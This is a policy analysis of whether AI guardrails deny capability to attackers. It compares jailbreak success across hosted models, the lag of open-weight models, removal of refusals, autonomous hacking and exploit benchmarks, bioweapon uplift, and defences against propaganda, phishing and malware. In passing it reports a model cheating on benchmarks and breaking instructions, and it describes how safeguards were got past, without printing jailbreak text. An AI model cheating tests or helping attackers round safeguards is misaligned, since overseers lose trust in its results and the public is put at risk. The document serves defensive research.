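| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, while none worked on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Timm and colleagues conclude that if one model refuses a terrorist, the terrorist could "shop around" for another that will help.

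The researchers didn't observe anyone doing this, and the low estimate of $58 assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's testing tools. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but didn't check whether following them would produce a working weapon or test whether a company would notice the attempts and ban the account. On the other hand, they left out more expensive attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model is secure.

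The tests didn't cover propaganda, but Timm and colleagues suspect that models that do badly on weapons and hacking are also weak in other areas, because companies have put most of their effort into those two. If so, a propagandist would find it even easier to switch models.

The least careful provider has a large effect on whether an attacker is refused by every model. Suppose an attacker can try five hosted models. Four refuse a certain request 95% of the time, and the fifth refuses it 20% of the time. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.95⁴ × 0.20, or about 16%. If the four strict providers raise their refusal rate to 99%, that chance rises only to 19%. If the fifth provider instead raises its rate to 90% and the others stay at 95%, the chance rises to 73%.

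These numbers are invented, and real refusals aren't independent, because different models often refuse the same requests. Many people won't try five services, but for those who will, a strict company's extra effort achieves little until its competitors catch up.

Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard that would require companies to protect their models against known jailbreaks with defences that some of their competitors already use. The lagging companies could probably make quick progress. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, although the other areas showed no such improvement.

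Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that an attacker can combine a weak unguarded model with a strong guarded one and get further than with the weak model alone.

A minimum standard for hosted models would not affect models stripped of their guardrails, so the value of a refusal would still depend on how much less those models can do than hosted ones.

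## How much capability an adversary gives up by self-hosting

In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by roughly four to eight months. That lag is the main drawback of self-hosting, although hardware and staff also cost money. How much the lag matters depends on the attack. A propagandist who wants news stories rewritten gives up almost no useful capability, while a criminal who wants software that breaks into companies by itself may have to wait for the next open model.

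### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail hosted ones by finding the hosted model that an open model can match and counting the months between the two releases. Most measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

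Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open model available on each day from January to late May and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better on this index. On average, that date was four months earlier.

That figure depends on a lenient rule. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.2 (153.7), but the scores are uncertain enough that it might count as level with GPT-5.2 under this rule. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

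CAISI borrows its method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability from test results and expresses it in points, with every 400 extra points multiplying the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

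CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the next leading open model, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent hosted model from February.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and hosted models only on hacking. It used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience. It also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the ranges. AISI trusts the second figure less because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

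The newest estimate is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) placed it on a separate Epoch AI index for hacking. Epoch AI built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits.

| Measurement (2026) | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
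| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

How far behind a model looks depends a lot on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and included some unpublished ones that developers can't train towards. The same thing happened with Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Government testers then found it well below the leading models at hacking.

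Edwards and Emberson think their four-month estimate is probably too short, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. They also can't count models that companies have built but not released.

A single figure also hides large differences between abilities, as Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, points out. These are some of the scores from CAISI's July assessment:

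| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Best hosted model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning a known browser flaw into an exploit | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |

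GLM-5.2 almost matches the best hosted model on exam questions but falls far behind when it has to build something that works. Part of this difference is an artefact of the exams, because a test on which every model scores over 90% can't show a large gap. Still, an attacker who wants explanations gives up less by self-hosting than one who wants working exploits.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, and its later figure is four to seven. But Epoch's measure of the general lag grew from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Months are also an imperfect measure of the gap, because a six-month lag represents more lost ability when hosted models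 improve faster.

None of these comparisons account for the guardrails an attacker would face on a hosted model. CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters switched off, and the public can't use them in that state. An attacker may therefore find that a private open model does more than a guarded hosted one. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 against its rivals, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The measured gap is therefore best understood as the ability that guardrails withhold, and attackers lose it by self-hosting only if they could otherwise have got past those guardrails.

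### When a lag protects anyone

If an open model can already do a task, refusing to do it on a hosted model denies nothing to an attacker who can self-host. If only the newest hosted models can do it, guardrails can keep the ability from that attacker until an open model catches up. With a lag of L months, and an ability that hosted models first had a months ago, the protection left is:

time left = L − a, or zero if a is larger than L

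If open models lag closed ones by six months, guardrails protect a new ability for six months. An ability that appeared five months ago has about a month of protection left, and one that appeared a year ago has none. This assumes that the guardrails work perfectly and that the attacker switches to the open model on the day it appears, which few would manage.

Models usually improve gradually, and CAISI's formula shows how the same gap can matter for one task and not for another. If GPT-5.5 succeeds at an easy task 99% of the time, the formula predicts that DeepSeek V4 Pro will succeed 88% of the time. If GPT-5.5 succeeds at a hard task half the time, the formula predicts that DeepSeek V4 Pro will succeed about 7% of the time.

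### A task with no protection left: rewriting the news

CopyCop probably rewrote its articles with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which Meta released in April 2024. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Hosted models could rewrite news well before that release, but any protection the delay gave ended more than two years ago.

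The work is also cheap. Rewriting all 19,000 articles that the network had published by March 2024 would cost about $99 at the prices CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model. This assumes that each article needed 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). A better hosted model might avoid leaving embarrassing notes at the end of articles, but an editor could also remove them.

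### A task with some protection left: long intrusions

AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release for download by 27 July, reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models finished in six and seven of theirs. A downloadable model that could sometimes finish the attack came less than four months after Mythos Preview, which could also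 finish it, was announced.

A success rate of one in ten is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. A gang that doesn't care which company it robs could try ten companies and expect to get into one. The attempts are also cheap, since AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at Z.ai's prices. But The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route to the goal. On a real network, a clumsy first attempt could alert the security team and cause the next nine to fail.

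Writing exploits was harder for Kimi K3. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, along with the fix for each. The most damaging result is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the victim's computer. The best hosted models wrote such an exploit for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 wrote none.

That protection did not last long. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 about four weeks after Kimi K3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but Epoch reached a similar conclusion with a different browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users get the update, and a skilled attacker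 can work out the flaw from the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working exploits that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

GLM-5.3's benchmark scores may overstate its ability, because a model that cheats can score well without the skill being tested. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests. A working Firefox exploit is better evidence of ability because it is harder to fake.

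The timing was similar on Irregular's own long attack scenarios. Every publicly tested model scored 0% on them at the end of 2025, and hosted models began solving some early in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* recorded the first successes by an open model that summer.

In late June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that open models had already closed the gap, so nobody could keep strong hacking ability in friendly hands. The claim was premature, because the best open model of the time scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By autumn, Uren seemed more nearly right about the abilities that had caused alarm in April, but hosted models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security and no planted route.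 With their hacking safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay six or seven months behind, an open model might solve it by the middle of 2027.

Until then, guardrails on the Astra models protect capabilities that attackers can't get from a model they download. The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software during the head start it gave them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show how dangerous even a short delay in that process has become.

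### What remains after someone removes the refusals

Removing a model's trained refusals takes few resources, but how much an attacker gains depends on how much knowledge the model already contained.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured this with what they call effective dangerous capability, a model's ability to give accurate and usable answers to harmful requests. The obvious test would ask real questions about building weapons and check the answers with experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They multiplied two simpler measurements instead:

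effective dangerous capability = share of harmful requests answered × accuracy on related questions

To measure compliance, the researchers used another model to help write 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, and an automated grader to judge whether each answer complied. To measure knowledge, they used an existing set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related subjects, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They also looked at the probability the model gave to each option, so they could measure its knowledge even when it refused to answer.

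The "safety gap" is how much this score changes when someone removes a model's safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The gap was wider for larger models.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a small model gets 35% of the questions right and a large one gets 80%. Both answer 10% of harmful requests with refusals in place and 95% without them. If a model's score is the product of these two rates, removing the refusals raises the small model's score from 0.035 to 0.33 and the large one's from 0.08 to 0.76. The refusals were equally effective in both models, but removing them made much more knowledge available from the large one.

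The score is a rough measure of capability. A model that knew nothing and never refused would score 0.25 by guessing at random among the four options. A model that chooses the right options may still be unable to guide someone through a long attack.

Later tests found that some newer open models have few refusals to remove, at least for technical work. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. Using simple methods, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against the guarded Claude models they tested. Removing safeguards this weak would give an attacker little extra help, so the safety gap would be small. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model is harmless or that its safeguards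 never did much, and only the model's score with safeguards removed can distinguish the two.

### The cost of running a large model

Large open models need expensive hardware. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the base model shared by GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 at 700 billion parameters. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that uses about one byte per parameter, or roughly 700 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes. Five would barely hold the model, while a server with eight would have memory left over for the computation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run it.

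Attackers can rent these chips, as CAISI did. Prices vary, so the table assumes a round $4 per chip per hour:

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Ten days' rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (small) | 8 billion | One gaming card | None, if the attacker owns one |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 8 | $7,680 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 64 | $61,440 |

Either sum is trivial for a state, and a successful ransomware gang could pay both from a single ransom. For an individual, several thousand dollars is a real obstacle. Renting also creates a customer record with the cloud company, although a criminal may use a false name and a stolen card.

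Attackers with only a home computer wait longer for a given level of capability than those who can rent a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. An opportunistic attacker may be a year behind the leading models while a gang with a rented server is six months behind. Attackers can avoid this disadvantage by paying a platform to run open models for them, but the platform's operators can see their requests.

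Self-hosting also takes skill. CAISI checked that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly by reproducing some of the scores published by the model's developer, Z.ai. When CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores dropped by 5 to 10%. An attacker who makes a similar mistake may never notice that the model is performing worse than it should. Still, the small models are easy enough to host that one contractor could run CopyCop's.

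Hosted customers get improvements automatically, whereas a self-hoster has to install and test each new model. GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor and should run on the same machines, but moving to Kimi K3 would take eight times as many chips. However, AISI points out that nobody can change or withdraw a private model, so an attacker who builds an operation around one can rely on it.

A competent programmer probably loses little by giving up hosted agent tools such as Claude Code. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with a simple agent that comes with Inspect, free software from AISI. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. A determined attacker could make that effort and might get better results than the testers did.

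### Biological weapons

A delay of a few months matters most when a single successful attack could kill enormous numbers of people. Suppose unrestricted access to a new model would raise the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one percentage point a year. Denying attackers that access for six months would then save 5,000 lives on average. No plausible six-month delay to propaganda or petty fraud would prevent nearly as much harm. These numbers are invented, and if the true increase were a hundredth as large, the delay would save 50 lives on average.

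Nobody has measured the gap in biology as carefully as the gap in hacking. The Next Web reported that SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, all of which could be used for both medicine and weapons. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. Other Chinese models answered even more. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would count as a safeguard failure, though it might not help anyone build a weapon.

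GLM-5.2 scored within a few points of the best hosted models on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which suggests that guardrails on hosted models no longer protect much textbook knowledge. Any protection that remains is more likely to be for harder work, such as planning experiments and finding out why they failed. In Anthropic's bird-flu case, weaker models gave mainly clerical help, which is consistent with that.

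### Is information the real obstacle?

All of this matters less if information isn't a would-be attacker's main obstacle. Sceptics argue that making a biological weapon depends on laboratory skill, equipment and materials, which a chatbot can't supply. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for controlling materials and screening DNA orders fits the sceptics' view.

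On the opposing view, expert advice can replace some of the missing skill. A novice may not know why an experiment failed, and an adviser who knows the literature could suggest what to try next. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results are a reason for caution, but they are much weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do help novices.

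*The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity explainer for policymakers, notes that people can download an open model and train it further on specialist material. A general test on the day of release may therefore underestimate what the model could do after skilled people train it. However, people with those skills need the model's advice least.

The two sides could learn more from trials than from another set of exam questions. In these trials, beginners would attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help. If the help made little difference, guardrails on biology would mostly burden researchers. If it made a large difference, even a few months' delay would be valuable, and publishing the weights of a model that gives such help would be very hard to justify.

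Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, defends openness by arguing that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. The gap is wider in biology, because a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, while a software company can send out a fix overnight.

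## Whether attackers are limited by making content or by reaching victims

An attacker with a private model can write a phishing email or a fake news story without anyone's permission, but the result still has to pass through email services, social networks, banks or other companies to reach a victim. These companies don't need to know which model produced it to try to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into defences at this stage.

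Whether that would prevent more harm than guardrails depends on what holds each kind of attack back. The harm can be split into four factors:

harm = attempts × share that reach a victim × share of those that succeed × harm per success

Halving any factor in the formula halves the harm, so the choice of defence depends on how much time and money the attacker needs to restore that factor. A propagandist who loses half their posts can generate as many again in minutes, but replacing an account with half a million followers may take years or a lot of money.

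### Measuring how far propaganda spreads

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) sorts influence operations into six categories by how many platforms and communities they reach and who repeats their claims. Researchers often use it to compare operations.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Chinese campaign against US tariffs and technology policy |
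| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Batches of comments from an Iranian operation |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Posts for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | The same Iranian operation's articles, under invented bylines |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | A Russian operation with a fake research centre in Latin America |
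| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None by October 2026 |

Nimmo now works for OpenAI, which rates its own cases on the scale. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that few of these cases rise above the first two categories.

A high rating shows that a claim spread, but not that it changed anyone's mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for campaigns that try to go viral but finds it limited for those that don't. For example, China's harassment of dissidents would score low even if every victim stopped posting.

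### One prompt and six accounts

The Rybar case, which OpenAI named Fish Food, is the closest thing to an experiment on content and reach. The users of several ChatGPT accounts wrote posts for Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for other accounts that declared no connection to it. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827.

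The same model and prompt produced both tweets, but one had over 2,600 times as many views. The account that posted it had about 725 times as many followers, which explains much of the difference. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

This comparison was uncontrolled. The tweets were worded differently, and the operators may have saved the best one for their biggest account. All six were machine-written, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a person would have written more popular ones. But the owner of an account with 600,000 followers could easily have written a tweet by hand, so a refusal would have hindered the operation very little.

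Followers matter less on platforms that recommend posts to strangers. Stop News, the Russian operation that returned after OpenAI disrupted it, posted 56 videos on a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers. OpenAI found that their view counts ranged from 87 to 63,300. A tool that makes videos easier to produce is more useful when each new video has its own chance of being recommended. But making more content doesn't guarantee an audience. In a Chinese operation called Nine-emdash Line, OpenAI found that the only replies to the AI-written comments often came from the operators' own accounts.

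### Dark Clark

The Russian operation with the fake research centre is the only one that OpenAI has rated Category Five. Johnson says OpenAI called it Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the operators used her name to hire the centre's unwitting researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles.

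In their most successful stunt, the operators say they emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The operation received its high rating partly because of that response.

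The operators needed a plausible sender, schools that would obey it, and reporters who would cover the result. They could have written the email without a chatbot, and they mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports.

The exceptions may have mattered, though. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the operation's claims led to fact-checks and official denials. During protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it. AI may therefore have had more effect than its small share of the work suggests, although a person could have written the same script.

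The operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with, but OpenAI found the Peruvian and Polish news stories independently.

### Getting past an editor

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has observed that, among the 30 influence operations it has exposed, those that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. If OpenAI measures reach by the Breakout Scale, this difference is partly due to how the scale is scored, because an article in the mainstream press earns a four even if hardly anyone reads it.

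The Iranian operation offers a fairer comparison because the same people used ChatGPT for both methods. They pitched articles about the war between the US and Iran under seven invented bylines and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also posted batches of comments on social media, but the comments attracted few views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

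But the articles also show that good writing can help a propagandist reach people. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks they would have struggled to do this a few years ago. A hosted model's refusal could reduce the reach of this kind of campaign, at least until the operators found another model that wrote good English.

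Editors can check whether an author is real without having to detect AI writing. In another operation, a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote articles that appeared on African news sites, often under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. It also found that his photograph matched one on the profile of a St Petersburg law student. Any of the editors could have made the same checks, however well the articles were written.

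### What takedowns achieve

Platforms and governments can remove a propaganda network's accounts, seize its web addresses or impose sanctions on the people behind it. Like guardrails, these measures should be judged by how much they hinder an attacker, because an attacker can replace a website as well as a model.

On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department seized more than thirty web addresses belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for imitating newspapers. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a group that investigates disinformation, found twelve replacement sites, most of them online within 24 hours. They had the same names with different endings, such as .cc or .so, and published as much as before (*Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures*, 2024). The new addresses were almost as good as the old ones for producing articles.

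Replacing the audience may have been harder. DFRLab found no evidence of widespread engagement with the replacement sites on traditional social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts linked to them. In a later sample of one type of Doppelganger post, DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) counted 10,066 posts from 9,184 X accounts, or about 1.1 posts per account. X banned many of the accounts soon after they started posting, and the operators kept replacing them, but DFRLab found no post with notable authentic engagement.

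DomainTools, a company that tracks web addresses, thinks Doppelganger reaches more people than this suggests. It estimates that a typical wave of stories reaches 1.5 to 2.7 million users. But it bases the estimate on subscriber counts and documented activity, and a subscriber doesn't necessarily see every post.

Sanctions haven't stopped Doppelganger either. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* found an apparently new imitation of the German magazine Der Spiegel at a web address registered in November 2024 through a London-based registry. It also found that many of the web addresses in the posts shared the same few server addresses, a pattern Alliance4Europe thinks a platform could easily trace. The operation might have grown faster without sanctions, so its survival doesn't prove they had no effect.

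There is better evidence that a ban can reduce the spread of openly Russian media. In March 2022 the European Union banned RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, studied 677,780 tweets by 146,633 users in seven European countries. They compared EU users who had been connected to the outlets with those who hadn't, then compared that difference with the same difference outside the EU. This helps separate the ban's effect from other changes when Russia invaded Ukraine. Pro-Russian output fell by 21.7% among connected EU users. In a simpler comparison with users outside the EU, it fell by 13.6% among all EU users.

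Caesmann and colleagues conclude that other suppliers of propaganda didn't fill the gap left by the ban on RT and Sputnik. The 2024 version of the study found that the ban's effect disappeared within two weeks, so the later result deserves some caution. If it is right, a likely reason is that RT and Sputnik had regular audiences who knew their names. Shutting down a fake newspaper that hardly anyone follows removes a much smaller audience. Unlike closing a fake account, banning a news outlet also restricts the press.

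The most detailed measurements of rebuilding come from the criminal market for booters, websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a victim's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those in operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites returned, with a median delay of one day. But the returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors, and the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%.

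The fall lasted at most about six weeks. A smaller round of seizures the following May had little measurable effect, and every seized site came back, with a median time of two days. In 2017 and 2018, British police had tried a cheaper approach, spending a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning would-be customers that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while those elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

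Sellers of criminal chatbots may be vulnerable in the same way, since they also need customers to find and trust them. A state-sponsored propaganda network doesn't depend on customers and can afford to keep buying new addresses. Removing it from a platform can still shrink its audience, but probably only while the platform keeps removing it.

### Keeping intruders out

The best defence for keeping intruders from reaching their victims is stronger than any defence available against propaganda. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that intruders first got in with stolen login details in 22% of breaches, through software flaws in 20% and by phishing in 16%. More secure logins can address much of the login theft and phishing, and patching addresses software flaws.

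A password is easy to steal because a victim can type it into a fake website. A phishing-resistant login uses a security key or a passkey, which signs a message from the website with a secret kept on the user's device. The signature is valid only for the genuine site's address, so even if a flawless email persuades someone to visit a fake bank site, the device won't produce a signature that works at the real one.

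In *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019), Google compared several ways of checking a login:

| Check | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

These figures predate modern chatbots, and the weaker methods may do worse now that attackers can write convincing messages in any language. Security keys should hold up better because they don't rely on the user noticing a fake. But an intruder can still get around them by stealing the record that keeps someone logged in, persuading a help desk to reset an account, or taking an access key that a program uses, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

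A patch removes a flaw for every attacker, but only once it is installed. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the flaws it studied in firewalls and other devices at the edge of their networks, and that fixes took a median of 32 days. That is too slow if attackers can build an exploit from a newly published fix, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The Next Web reported that on 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found during audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26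 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

It is unclear whether fast patching prevented a disaster or attackers moved more slowly than people feared. Either way, some organisations had to choose between turning visitors away and risking a break-in. That choice would have been easier if attackers had been unable to write such exploits for a few more weeks, which is a reason to keep guardrails on the most capable hosted models even if defenders eventually patch everything.

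### Why rebuilt malware defeats signatures

Malware detection depends more on what the attacker can make. Traditional security software looks for signatures, which are patterns of code found in known malicious files. Analysts identify a pattern in a sample and send it to every customer. The method fails if the attacker removes the pattern without changing what the file does.

Attackers have disguised malware in this way for decades, but substantial changes used to take skilled work. The Russian spies known as GTG-20006 left it to AI agents. A simple calculation shows why speed matters. If a version works for d days before a signature catches it, and the attacker needs r days to build the next one, the share of time in which the attacker has working malware is:

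share of time = d / (d + r)

Suppose each version of a piece of malware works for one day before signatures block it. An attacker who needs a week to rebuild it has working malware 12.5% of the time. If an AI agent cuts the rebuilding to an hour, the share rises to 96%. If analysts then wrote signatures twice as fast, the share would fall only to 92%.

Defenders can look at what a program does instead of how its code is written. A program that encrypts thousands of files in a minute is suspicious, and ransomware can't easily avoid encrypting files. Behavioural detection can also flag harmless programs, such as backup software that touches thousands of files, and attackers can test against it in private. But to evade it, they have to change what their program does, which is harder than changing its code.

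CrowdStrike, a security company, found in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2024 used no malware, often because the intruder logged in with someone else's account. Against those attacks, a phishing-resistant login is more useful than a better malware scanner.

### Stopping the money in a scam

Scammers have to find a victim, win their trust and collect the money. AI can help with all three, but it is most useful for winning trust, which can take weeks of conversation.

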